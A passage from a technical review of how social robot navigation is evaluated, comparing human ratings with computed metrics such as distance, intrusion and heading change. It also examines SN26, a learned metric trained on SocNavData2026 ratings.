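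Long questionnaires tire people, and repeated trials make this worse. Agrawal and colleagues' participants answered 8 questions after each of 9 trials, or 72 in all. In Goyal and colleagues' first study, each person gave about 100 ratings and also wrote comments. For SocNavData2026, 49 people rated an average of 132 trajectories each. Pirk and colleagues kept their questionnaire short, but answering it still took 20 to 40 seconds, about as long as the encounter. Trepella and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the experiment, which avoids interruptions but relies on memory.

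### Where the rater stands

In one of Pirk and colleagues' runs, the robot met a participant at a blind corner and drove onto their foot. The participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them and strongly disagreed that it had moved to avoid them. Pirk and colleagues note that an outside observer would hardly have noticed the contact. Someone rating the run from a recording would probably have given it a better score.

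Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of viewpoint more systematically. In their virtual scene, two groups of three people walked toward each other while a robot made its way through them. Each of the 24 participants saw three versions of the robot's behaviour, once from above, once as a pedestrian whom the robot passed at 2.53 m, and once as the pedestrian it passed at 0.95 m. In one version the robot changed lanes late, and in another it changed early. In the third, it took the early path and also nodded its head at the participant. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

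| Robot's behaviour | Sociability: above | Sociability: far | Sociability: near | Disturbance: above | Disturbance: far | Disturbance: near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late lane change | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Early lane change | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Early lane change with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |

People rated disturbance significantly higher from the nearby view than from the overhead or distant view. They rated sociability significantly lower from the nearby view than from the distant view, but the nearby and overhead ratings did not differ significantly.

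Sociability ratings were 0.5 to 0.75 points lower from nearby than from above without the nod, but 0.5 points higher with it. The comparison between viewpoints combines all three versions, so these differences partly cancel out. A study of 24 people could also easily miss a moderate difference. The results therefore don't show that researchers can judge sociability from above.

The overhead view was also a flat picture, while the pedestrians' views were immersive, so some of the extra disturbance from nearby could come from feeling present in the scene. Comparing the near and far pedestrians avoids this problem because both views were immersive, and it gave the same result for disturbance.

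For the nearest pedestrian, the nod raised average sociability from 3.50 to 4.48. For the far pedestrian, it rose from 4.00 to 4.71, which the paper's table lists as just significant and its text as not significant. Disturbance also rose, by 0.40 and 0.55 points, but neither increase was significant. People apparently found the nodding robot friendlier but were no more at ease with how close it came. The robot also slowed to 60 percent of its normal speed while it nodded, which may explain some of the increase in sociability.

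*Metrics vs Surveys* used animations seen from above for all of its ratings. It argues that these let raters see speeds, distances and the smoothness of paths clearly, but acknowledges that the raters did not share a space with the robot. Overhead ratings may be adequate for deciding which of two paths is smoother or shows more foresight, but they are a poor basis for deciding how close a robot may come to someone.

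One advantage of the overhead view is that it can hide who is a robot. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* describes a planned experiment in which observers would watch robots and people as moving shapes, without knowing which were which. Their ratings would then depend on the movement and not on what they think of robots.

### Attitudes, familiarity and culture

People's attitudes toward robots can strongly affect some ratings. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, participants filled in NARS before the trials, and their scores for unease about interacting with robots accounted for 39 percent of the variance in sociability ratings. A laboratory with less nervous volunteers might therefore report higher sociability ratings for the same robot. Comparisons are safer when each participant rates every controller, as in this experiment, because an uneasy person will tend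 to mark all of them down.

None of the NARS scores was significantly related to disturbance. Agrawal and colleagues take this to mean that disturbance depends on the robot's behaviour rather than on people's attitudes. The effect of distance is consistent with this interpretation, but most disturbance ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so a relationship with attitudes would be hard to detect.

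General attitudes are also a poor guide to what people want in particular cases. The 70 respondents in *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) showed no negative attitude to robots on NARS. After watching simulations of a robot passing people, they still preferred it to keep farther away from a child or an old person. Only about three respondents were under 18 and six were over 65, so nearly everyone was answering for people in another age group. Older people may well want more room, but some children would probably like the robot to come closer.

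The people who answer in person are mostly young and used to technology. Goyal and colleagues recruited from a university, and participants in their first study were 22 on average and rated their familiarity with robotics at 3.7 out of 5. Trepella and colleagues' participants were Italian volunteers aged 20 to 40. Three-quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. Takayama and Pantofaru found that people with experience of robots need less space around robots, so these groups may well be more tolerant than hospital visitors.

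Novelty could raise or lower ratings, because a first encounter with a robot can be exciting or alarming. Researchers often include a practice round, but a few minutes of practice can't show how people will feel after a month. Leichtmann and colleagues' participants grew more tolerant with practice, but the person who met Pirk and colleagues' robot 90 times hardly changed their overall ratings.

Researchers can reach people who would never volunteer for a study by stopping them after they have met a robot in public. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study in which passers-by at a train station answered questions about their trust in a cleaning robot and whether they accepted it. Such a study includes people who are in a hurry or carrying luggage. Researchers can't repeat the same encounter with another controller, so this method is better for finding problems than for ranking robots.

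Evidence about culture is thin. *Metrics vs Surveys* used raters from Italy, Spain and France but reports only their combined results. Goyal and colleagues examined one local custom, the side on which people pass. In their American hallway, 69 percent of encounters ended with both parties on the same conventional side. This rose to 81 percent with the robot that signalled its destination, but that robot had the worst average ratings for competence and discomfort. The figure was only 51 percent with the robot that picked a side at random and kept to it, yet people moved more smoothly around that one. Keeping to the usual side was evidently not enough to earn a good rating, but the controllers differed in other ways too, so people may still care about the custom.

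### Raters who disagree with the average

When people rate the same run differently, researchers have to decide whether some of the ratings are wrong. For SocNavData2026, 49 people rated videos that showed robot trajectories from above, including 15 control videos that were the same for everyone. Five of the control videos appeared twice, to check whether each person rated them consistently. The researchers dropped the 15 participants who had not rated all the control videos, which left 34.

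They then measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements much more weight than small ones. For two sets of $n$ ratings, $x$ and $y$, it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (x_i-y_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between ratings of the same video, and the denominator is the average expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

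The researchers averaged the control ratings of everyone whose agreement with themselves was above 0.4. They removed anyone whose self-agreement was below 0.1 or whose agreement with that average was below 0.2. This stage removed 12 people and left 22. Eight people failed on self-agreement and six on agreement with the average, so two must have failed both tests, and four must have been removed only because they disagreed with the others.

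Screening raters makes sense because some people click at random to finish sooner and others misunderstand the task. The ratings are used to train a model that predicts human scores, and random answers would make it less accurate. Removing someone who gives the same video very different scores is easy to justify.

Raters can disagree with the average and still be consistent. Suppose a few raters walk with a stick and give low scores whenever a robot passes quickly, because they couldn't jump aside in time. Each would score consistently and agree with the others in the group, but not with the majority. Removing them would make the data more uniform, but it would exclude the people a fast robot is most likely to hurt. In Bicchieri's account, a norm exists within a particular population, so raters who deviate in the same way may be following the norms of a different population.

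This form of kappa also penalises strict raters. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the group gives four runs 5, 6, 7 and 8, while one rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's correlation is 1, because the order is identical. But the average squared difference is 16, compared with 18.5 expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.14 and the rater fails the test. Excluding this rater would discard ratings that are useful to a researcher who wants to know which robot is better.

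The four people may still have been careless. A self-agreement of 0.1 is barely better than chance, and the researchers point out that, with so few repeated videos, small changes in a person's answers can greatly affect the result. They set the limit low to avoid discarding too many people, so passing the test is weak evidence that someone applies a stable standard.

Screening also makes people seem to agree more than they do, because the researchers kept raters partly for agreeing. It would be better to repeat more videos and keep everyone who rates them consistently, including those who disagree with the majority. Removing the four raters did no harm if their scores would have changed a month later, but if they gave the same unusual scores again, the dataset would need to represent a second standard.

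## How far computed metrics agree with human ratings

Testing how well a computed metric agrees with human judgment requires metric values and human ratings for the same runs, and few researchers have collected both. Agrawal and colleagues point out that most navigation studies either skip ratings or get them from a few people in a scripted laboratory test. The SocNavData2026 team looked for existing datasets of rated robot trajectories and found none.

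### Twenty-four runs seen from above

*Metrics vs Surveys* uses recordings of a small wheeled robot driving at up to 0.6 m/s in a 4 by 5 m laboratory area. The eight scenarios include passing someone in a corridor, overtaking, crossing the paths of two or three people, and making a blind turn into a narrow passage. In another, a "curious person" follows the robot and gets in its way. The researchers recorded three runs of each scenario, with the controllers set up to behave more sociably in some runs than in others.

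Seventy people watched overhead animations of the runs and rated unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. A program calculated 11 metrics for the same runs: time to goal, path length, cumulative heading change, average speed, total social work, social work per second, average distance to the closest person, and the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones.

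The researchers counted a metric as tracking a rating if Spearman's coefficient was above 0.4 in absolute value and Kendall's above 0.25, both statistically significant. By this standard, distance and time in the zones tracked unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Average speed tracked only foresight. Only time to goal tracked smoothness, although the researchers had expected cumulative heading change to do so. Social work did not clearly track any rating, and the researchers call it too noisy to be reliable.

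With 11 metrics and four ratings, there are 44 pairs to test, so about two would pass a 5 percent significance test by luck even if no metric was related to any rating. The results for distance are probably not luck, because several distance metrics tracked several ratings. But those metrics overlap heavily, since a robot that stays farther away also spends less time in the intimate zone, so their agreement isn't several separate confirmations.

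It's also hard to tell whether viewers were responding to distance itself. In some runs the controller had an extra penalty for coming near people, which would have changed when the robot turned and how fast it moved, as well as how far away it stayed. Distance is also one of the easiest things to see from above.

### Grouping the runs

The researchers also examined whether the 11 metrics together sort runs the way people do. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, to divide the 24 runs into two groups by their ratings and then, separately, by their metrics. They compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index.

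The index is based on pairs of runs, of which there are 276. The two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two runs together or both keep them apart. The plain Rand index, $RI$, is the share of pairs on which they agree. Two unrelated groupings would agree on about half the pairs by chance, so the adjusted index corrects for the expected agreement, $E[RI]$:

$$ARI = \frac{RI - E[RI]}{1 - E[RI]}$$

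It is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and slightly negative when they agree less than chance would predict.

Suppose the ratings divide the runs into two groups of 12, and the metrics put three runs in the wrong group. The two groupings disagree on a pair when exactly one of its runs is misplaced, which happens for 3 × 21, or 63, pairs. They agree on the other 213, so the Rand index ($RI$) is 0.77. The expected agreement is 0.50, which makes the adjusted Rand index 0.54.

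That is the best result in the study. Grouping the runs by all 11 metrics gave −0.04, no better than chance. The researchers then tried all 2,047 possible sets of metrics and reported the four that agreed best with the ratings. The last column shows how many runs would have to be in the wrong group to produce each value, if the groups were about equal in size.

| Metrics used | Adjusted Rand index | Misplaced runs out of 24 |
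|---|---|---|
| All 11 | −0.04 | 11 or 12 |
| Speed, social work per second, intimate zone, personal zone, average distance | 0.54 | 3 |
| Time to goal, speed, path length, social work per second, intimate zone, personal zone | 0.42 | 4 |
| Speed, social zone, average distance | 0.42 | 4 |
| Time to goal, speed, social work per second, personal zone, average distance | 0.31 | 5 |

The researchers chose this set of metrics because it did best on these 24 runs, so misplacing only three is less impressive than it would be for a set chosen in advance. A long enough search will turn up a good match even among useless candidates. A program that assigns each run to a group by tossing a coin has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of misplacing three runs or fewer. With 2,047 such programs, the chance that at least one does this well is about 43 percent.

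The real sets share most of their metrics, so they amount to far fewer than 2,047 separate attempts, and luck is a less likely explanation than the coin-tossing example suggests. Still, the best set would almost certainly do worse on new runs. The result is also sensitive to the choice of metrics. Replacing time in the intimate zone with time to goal in the best set gives the last set in the table and lowers the index from 0.54 to 0.31.

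Researchers have two standard ways to check for this kind of overfitting. They can choose the set using six of the scenarios and test it on the other two, or they can shuffle the ratings among the runs, repeat the whole search many times, and count how often the shuffled ratings produce an index of 0.54. *Metrics vs Surveys* does neither, but it acknowledges that 24 runs are few and recommends its sets only for preliminary screening, since the final verdict still requires surveys.

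The researchers also added up, for each metric, the index of every set that contained it. Time in the intimate zone, average distance, time in the personal zone, speed and time to goal had the highest totals. These totals depend less on any one set scoring well by chance, so they are better evidence that distance matters. Social work per second isn't among these five, yet it appears in three of the four best sets. It may help in combination with other metrics, or the search may have selected it even though it is irrelevant.

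The near-zero result for all 11 metrics may understate their agreement with human ratings, because the researchers scaled metrics and ratings differently. For each metric, they gave the best of the three runs in a scenario a score of 1 and the others less, but they only divided the ratings by five. If viewers disliked all three runs of the blind turn, all three would have low ratings, but the best of them would still score 1 on distance.

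### Overall scores for thousands of runs

*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* uses many more runs because its goal was to train a model on ratings. Its dataset, SocNavData2026, began with 4,427 trajectories: 109 from a furnished room at Aston University, 73 from the office recordings of Hirose and colleagues, and 4,245 from simulators. The researchers made further versions by removing walls, which brought the total to 7,472. In every run, the robot moved at up to 2 m/s toward a fixed goal in an area 6 to 10 m across.

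Raters watched each trajectory from above, read a randomly generated description of the context, and gave a single overall score from 0 to 1. After screening the raters, the researchers had scores from 22 people for 4,402 trajectories, so most trajectories seem to have had only one rater each. The researchers correlated the scores with 16 hand-crafted metrics on 211 trajectories set aside for testing.

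| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Smallest distance to an object | −0.006 | 0.100 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.387 | −0.365 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Share of time within 0.6 m | −0.271 | −0.341 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m | −0.184 | −0.252 |
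| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Most people within 0.6 m at once | −0.303 | −0.328 |
| Most people within 0.8 m at once | −0.253 | −0.283 |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Highest "fear" (a danger score) | −0.341 | −0.303 |
| Highest "panic" (another danger score) | −0.128 | −0.156 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Cumulative heading change | 0.049 | 0.035 |

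The strongest correlations are about 0.42 in size, so even the best metric accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores. With 211 runs, a true correlation of 0.4 would typically come out between 0.3 and 0.5, which means a luckier sample wouldn't have produced much stronger correlations.

The metrics that agreed best with human ratings mostly register serious failures, such as hitting something or coming within 40 cm of a person. Collisions with objects lowered scores about as much as collisions with people did. That makes sense for an overall score, since a robot that drives into a table is doing badly whether or not anyone is nearby. A metric can therefore correlate with overall scores without measuring anything social.

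Intrusion tracked the scores more closely as the threshold shrank from 0.8 m to 0.6 m to 0.4 m. The 1.2 m threshold that Wang and colleagues suggest for general use might do worse still, but the researchers didn't test it. Part of the 0.4 m threshold's advantage may come from collisions, which would usually count as intrusions too. The largest number of people within 0.4 m at once tracked the scores about as well as the share of time spent that close. In most runs that number is probably 0 or 1, so whether the robot ever came that close seems to matter more than how long it stayed.

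Path efficiency and cumulative heading change had almost no relationship with the raters' scores. A robot may turn because its controller is faulty or because it is making room for someone. If raters lower their scores for the first and raise them for the second, the two effects will largely cancel out.

### Why the two coefficients disagree about distance

Whether the smallest distance to a person looks like a useful proxy for human ratings depends on the correlation measure. Its Pearson correlation is 0.009, close to zero, but its Spearman correlation of 0.397 is among the highest in the table.

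Part of the difference must come from ratings levelling off once the robot is far enough away. But levelling off rarely brings Pearson's coefficient down to zero. In the invented corridor runs, the first person's ratings levelled off sharply and the coefficient was still 0.74. A more likely explanation is that a few recorded distances were extremely large. SocNavData2026 seems to include runs with nobody present, since the model's inputs include a flag for whether there are people in the scene, and a program has to record some number for the smallest distance in an empty room. Here are six invented runs in which it records 100 m:

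| Run | Smallest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.0 m | 0.80 |
| 6 | Nobody present (100 m) | 0.52 |

For the first five runs, Pearson's coefficient is 0.99. Adding the sixth lowers it to 0.01, because the fitted line now runs from a cluster of points near zero to a single point at 100 m with an average score. Spearman's coefficient only falls from 1 to 0.83, because it depends only on the order of the distances, not on how much larger 100 m is than the rest.

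The same thing probably happened to time to collision, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.121 and a Spearman correlation of 0.313. Time to collision is infinite when two movers aren't on a collision course, so a program has to substitute some large number. Researchers who want to use Pearson's coefficient could leave out runs without people and cap distances at about 1.5 m, since comfort hardly changes beyond that.

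### Ratings from people in the room

Trepella and colleagues had people rate a robot they had met in person. They used the same model of robot and essentially the same eight scenarios as *Metrics vs Surveys*, and ran each of eight controllers five times in every scenario. Thirty people took part in varying combinations and rated safety, friendliness, naturalness and avoidance foresight. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 of the 320 runs. It ran out of time in 24, hit the surroundings in eight and hit a person in seven. Its navigation software failed in the other three.

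Six of the controllers were versions of two planners. The dynamic window approach (DWA) compares the speeds and turns available to the robot at each moment, while model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many possible paths and steers toward those with lower penalties. Each planner had a plain version that only avoided obstacles, a version that also penalized coming near people, and a version that also penalized social work. The other two controllers, ORCA and the social force model, steered the robot by rules that simulators commonly use for crowds.

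In the corridor-passing scenario, where one person walked toward the robot, the averages were:

| Controller | Average distance to the person | Safety (1 to 5) | Foresight (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 1.80 m | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| DWA | 1.87 m | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| DWA with social-work cost | 1.88 m | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| DWA with nearness cost | 1.92 m | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| MPPI with nearness cost | 1.93 m | 3.40 | 3.20 |
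| ORCA | 2.22 m | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| MPPI | 2.24 m | 3.60 | 4.20 |
| MPPI with social-work cost | 2.30 m | 4.00 | 4.20 |

Distance and rated safety are positively correlated (Pearson 0.67, Spearman 0.81). But distance can't explain why the safety ratings of four of the controllers ranged from 1.40 to 3.40 on a five-point scale, since their average distances were all between 1.87 and 1.93 m.

The distance here is an average over the whole run, since nobody can pass a robot at 1.9 m in a corridor 2 m wide. Two controllers could therefore have nearly the same average even if one came much closer to the person while passing. Some of the distance may also be due to the participants, who were free to step aside to avoid a collision. Plain DWA had the lowest ratings for both safety and foresight, which would fit a robot that relied on the person to move out of the way.

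Safety ratings correlated more strongly with foresight ratings (Pearson correlation of 0.92) than with distance. This could mean people feel safe when a robot reacts early. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so a good or bad general impression would have pushed both in the same direction.

Trepella and colleagues describe distance and safety as strongly correlated in the passing scenario and in one of the crossing scenarios. Spearman's coefficient, calculated from their published averages for all seven scenarios with safety ratings, varies a great deal:

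| Scenario | Spearman, distance and safety |
|---|---|
| Passing | 0.81 |
| Overtaking | 0.41 |
| Two people crossing from the same side | 0.79 |
| Two people crossing from opposite sides | −0.42 |
| Three people crossing | 0.57 |
| Narrow turn | 0.52 |
| Mixed | 0.24 |

The coefficients are highest for the two scenarios that the researchers chose as illustrations. When two people crossed from opposite sides, the relationship between average distance and safety rating was reversed. The controller with the largest average distance, 0.94 m, had the lowest safety rating, 1.90, and the one with the smallest, 0.64 m, had the second highest, 3.70. With only eight controllers in each comparison, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the values for the other five scenarios could easily be chance. The average across all seven scenarios is about 0.4, though, so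 the relationship tends to be positive.

### Differences that survived correction

The researchers ran 39 tests, one for each rating in each scenario, to see whether the controllers' ratings differed. They corrected for the number of tests with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/39, or about 0.0013, the next below 0.05/38, and so on. Only the difference in naturalness in the narrow turn was significant after this correction. DWA with the social-work cost averaged 1.00 there, while plain MPPI and MPPI with the social-work cost both averaged 3.90. The DWA robot had stopped in the middle of the corner just as a pedestrian appeared, and it failed in four of its five runs.

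The computed metrics distinguished the controllers more often, in 12 of 40 tests, seven of them for cumulative heading change. Average distance differed significantly in only two scenarios, neither of which was corridor passing. So although distance and safety were neatly related in corridor passing, the study couldn't establish that the controllers differed in either. The differences may still be real, because five runs per controller are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The researchers themselves say that most of their comparisons are only tendencies.

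Heading change separated the controllers well but did not reliably predict how natural they seemed to people. In the overtaking scenario, ORCA turned by a total of 31.8 radians, or about five full circles, while plain MPPI turned by 1.5, but their naturalness ratings were 3.25 and 3.60. When two people crossed from the same side, ORCA turned about four times as much as DWA with the social-work cost but was rated more natural (2.50 against 1.30), probably because the DWA robot stuttered.

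Social work agreed little better with human ratings. In the two scenarios chosen as illustrations, the version with the social-work cost in each planner family produced the least social work and had the highest or joint highest friendliness rating. But when two people crossed from opposite sides, DWA with that cost had both the least social work and the lowest friendliness rating of the three DWA versions.

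### Comfort beside a faster robot

Another comparison from 2026, by Jafari and colleagues, draws on 158 usable encounters with their remote-controlled robot in a hallway. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the robot's movement using distance correlation. This statistic, which is unrelated to physical distance, runs from 0 to 1 and detects any kind of relationship, including one that rises and then falls.

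The smallest projected time to collision (the time until contact if the gap kept closing at its current rate) had the highest value, 0.27. Minimum distance had 0.22 and the robot's speed 0.21. These figures aren't comparable with Pearson's or Spearman's coefficients, and even unrelated measures usually get a value above zero. For example, the sharpest curve in the robot's path had 0.11, but when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the value was at least that high about 73 percent of the time.

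The team also built rules to predict whether a person was comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. Two of the rules each used a single measure, and the third combined all six. The team had complete data for 145 encounters, and people were comfortable in 95 of them.

| Rule for predicting "comfortable" | Correct predictions out of 145 |
|---|---|
| Always | 95 |
| Minimum distance of at least 1.0 m | 82 |
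| Projected time to collision of at least 0.7 s | 72 |
| Combined score from all six measures | 96 |

Always predicting "comfortable" would have beaten both single-measure rules and come within one encounter of the combined rule. The combined rule does have some predictive value, since people were comfortable in 78 percent of the encounters it classed as comfortable and in 49 percent of the rest. But the researchers set its weights by looking at plots of the same encounters, so it would probably do worse with new people. They acknowledge that a proper test needs separate data.

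In their later comparison of navigation methods, Jafari and colleagues also asked participants about smoothness, distance and speed separately. Ratings of distance followed the measured minimum distance closely, while ratings of overall comfort followed it less closely. A metric is evidently a better proxy for ratings of what it measures than for ratings of the whole encounter.

In the same experiment, runs with similar minimum distances received different ratings. One autonomous controller kept an average minimum distance of 0.99 m, and a human operator driving the robot remotely at 1.4 m/s kept 0.95 m. People rated the operator's driving as significantly smoother, with a median of 5 against 4, and the researchers think this smoothness is why remote-controlled runs were more comfortable. They could not say which features of the movement made it feel smooth.

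Stopping early may be one reason people rate a robot poorly. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), from the same laboratory, describes a controller that responds to pedestrians from farther away by slowing down. Some participants interpreted the robot's stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort, although the robot would score well on a distance metric for stopping well short of them.

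### How much agreement to expect

The three main datasets differ in almost everything that could affect agreement:

| | *Metrics vs Surveys* | SocNavData2026 | Trepella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs compared | 24, all real | 211, mostly simulated | 320, all real, averaged by controller |
| Raters | 70 viewers | 22 viewers | 30 participants |
| Viewpoint | Above | Above | In the scene |
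| What they rated | Four qualities | Overall quality | Four qualities |
| Ratings behind each score | About 70 | Usually 1 | About 5 to 15 |

Both sets of viewers saw the runs from above. Close passes seem less disturbing from there than they do to the person being passed, so these ratings may understate how much distance matters. The laboratory participants felt the robot's closeness, but each saw only part of what it did and had to remember it until the end of the experiment.

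Even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with ratings, because ratings are noisy. If $R$ is the reliability of the ratings (the share of their variation that isn't noise), the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R}$$

Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. If one person's ratings have a reliability of $R_1$, the average over $k$ people has

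$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

Suppose $R_1$, the reliability of one person's ratings, is only 0.3. A perfect metric would then have a correlation of 0.55 with one person's ratings, 0.83 with the average of five people's, and 0.98 with the average of 70. Noisy raters therefore can't explain much of the disagreement in *Metrics vs Surveys*. The paper's main weakness is that it has only 24 runs, so an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75.

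Most scores in SocNavData2026 come from one person, so noise could matter more there, but a model trained on the rest of the dataset reached a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the scores of the same 211 runs, which it couldn't have done if the scores were mostly noise. The highest correlation that noise allows must therefore be at least about 0.80, so with perfectly reliable scores the strongest hand-crafted metric would rise from 0.42 to 0.52 at most. Most of the shortfall comes from what the metrics leave out. The scores are probably this reliable because the runs include some very bad driving, and people agree more readily about a collision than about whether a robot should have passed at 70 or 90 cm. Runs would be harder for both raters and metrics to score if all the controllers avoided collisions.

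For corridor passing in the study by Trepella and colleagues, each safety figure averages about five ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6. A gap of 0.4 between two controllers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the two-point gap between controllers at nearly the same distance is hard to explain by variation in the ratings alone.

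Some of the disagreement also arises because one rating covers a whole run. A participant may be remembering two bad seconds, while the metric averages over twenty. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) try to predict impressions from people's non-verbal behaviour instead of asking them. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes their dataset, in which sixty people in virtual reality followed a robot through a warehouse. At random moments the program paused and asked how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. Each of the 2,964 samples pairs a rating with the eight seconds of movement before it. The pauses interrupt the encounter, but a metric calculated over the same eight seconds would have a better chance of matching the rating.

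More runs would also help, since estimating a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 270 independent runs. Trepella and colleagues have published the trajectories and ratings from all their runs, 280 of which were in scenarios with safety ratings. Anyone could use them to compare the closest approach in each run with what the people in that run reported. Because the same 30 people rated many runs, those 280 would provide less information than 280 independent runs, but they would still be a much better test than eight averages per scenario.

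## Learned metrics that predict an overall human rating

SN26, the learned metric in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, is a model trained on human ratings of whole trajectories. It gives each run a single score from 0 to 1. On the 211 test runs from SocNavData2026, SN26 had a Pearson correlation of 0.797 with human scores, while the best hand-crafted metrics had correlations of about 0.42.

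SN26 is probably the strongest argument so far for using a single score. With a formula, an engineer has to set the distance thresholds and decide how to weigh a collision against a slow trip. SN26's raters made those trade-offs when they judged each run, and the model is trained to predict their ratings. The raters also knew the robot's task, so they could make allowances for an urgent errand, and the score can reflect that.

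### From single moments to whole runs

Earlier learned metrics covered much less of a run. SocNav1, a dataset from 2020, has ratings of still scenes with a robot, people and objects, and records who was interacting with whom. SocNav2, from 2022, added short periods of movement and a goal for the robot. Neither dataset included the reason for the robot's trip.

A score for a single moment can miss problems that develop over time. In the reciprocal dance, a robot may keep a reasonable distance and speed at every moment, yet repeatedly dodge to the same side as the person it is trying to pass. Adding up the scores for each moment doesn't fully solve this, because holding one person up for ten seconds may cause more annoyance than delaying ten people for one second each.

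### How SN26 scores a run

1. Someone describes the robot's task in a sentence or two.
2. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converts the description into ten numbers. For urgency, the prompt asks for the task's percentile among other tasks the model could imagine, so an answer of 95 becomes 0.95. The other prompts cover importance, risk, suitable speed, the distances to keep from people and objects, comfort versus efficiency, predictability, and how far bumping into a person or an object would be justified.
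3. For each time step $t$, a program joins these context numbers, $c_t$, to the robot's own motion, $f_t$, and a set of hand-crafted measures, $m_t$, such as the distance to the nearest person and whether the robot has hit anything:

$$x_t = f_t \,\Vert\, m_t \,\Vert\, c_t$$

4. A recurrent neural network reads the steps in order and updates a running summary of the trajectory.
5. After the last step, a small second network turns the summary into a score from 0 to 1.

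Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between these scores and the raters'.

SN26 therefore still depends on hand-crafted metrics, including intrusion at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m. Some of its social judgment also comes from the language model, which sets how far a robot on a given errand should stay from people. The human ratings determine only how much the model's answer affects the score. Claude gave the lowest error of the five language models the researchers tried, so changing the language model can change the scores even if the runs and ratings stay the same.

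### Accuracy on new runs

SN26's Spearman correlation with the raters was 0.684, and its mean absolute error was 0.160, about a third of the distance from "fair" to "extremely good" on the raters' slider. The lower Spearman figure suggests that the model is better at separating very good runs from very bad ones than at ranking runs of similar quality, which is what someone choosing between two competent controllers needs.

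SN26 did much better on the 15 control videos that every rater had scored, with a mean absolute error of only 0.053 against each video's average rating. If those videos are typical, most of the 0.160 error comes from differences between individual raters, and SN26 predicts the average rating quite well. But the researchers had selected the raters partly for their agreement on these same videos, which makes the average easier to predict.

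SN26's training and test sets contain different trajectories, but the same 22 people rated both sets, so the results don't show how well SN26 would predict anyone else's ratings.

The researchers removed one group of inputs at a time to find out which mattered. The last column is the concordance correlation, which is 1 only when the predicted scores equal the human ones.

| Inputs removed | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
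|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.776 |
| Intrusion flags | 0.191 | 0.652 |
| Collision flags | 0.190 | 0.650 |
| Reaching the goal, distance to it | 0.190 | 0.681 |
| Goal tolerances, presence of people and walls | 0.183 | 0.700 |
| Distances to people, objects and walls | 0.173 | 0.726 |
| Robot's position and heading | 0.167 | 0.753 |
| Robot's speed and acceleration | 0.165 | 0.760 |
| Path efficiency and progress through the run | 0.165 | 0.757 |
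| Number of people nearby | 0.165 | 0.755 |
| Time to collision, "fear" and "panic" | 0.164 | 0.754 |
| Context: importance, comfort, predictability | 0.165 | 0.742 |
| Context: urgency, suitable speed | 0.162 | 0.774 |
| Context: risk, distances, excuses for bumping | 0.161 | 0.768 |

Removing context inputs made little difference, which the researchers attribute partly to inconsistent answers from the language model. But they removed only one context group at a time, so the remaining groups could have made up for the missing one. For example, an urgent task is usually important too. The table has no row for removing all ten numbers.

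The intrusion result is a reason to read the whole table cautiously. An intrusion flag records whether anyone was within a certain distance, and another input counts the people within that distance. The flag is raised whenever the count is above zero, so removing the flags should lose almost no information, yet it raised the error more than any other removal. Either the network learns more easily from flags than from counts, or its accuracy varies between training runs. Either way, differences of 0.001 to 0.005 are too small to show how much context matters.

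### Fire extinguishers and virus samples

The researchers also tested the effect of context directly, by scoring the same simulated movements under different task descriptions. In one, a restaurant robot has detected a fire and is looking for an extinguisher. In another, a robot is carrying laboratory samples containing a deadly virus. The simulated robot passed one or three people at four speeds, from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s, along 101 paths that swung out by different amounts.

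In the fire task, every run at 0.2 m/s scored close to zero. The fastest runs and those that passed close to people lost more points in the virus sample task than in the fire task, so the robot had to leave more room to score well. An office robot that was only checking attendance lost fewer points for being slow.

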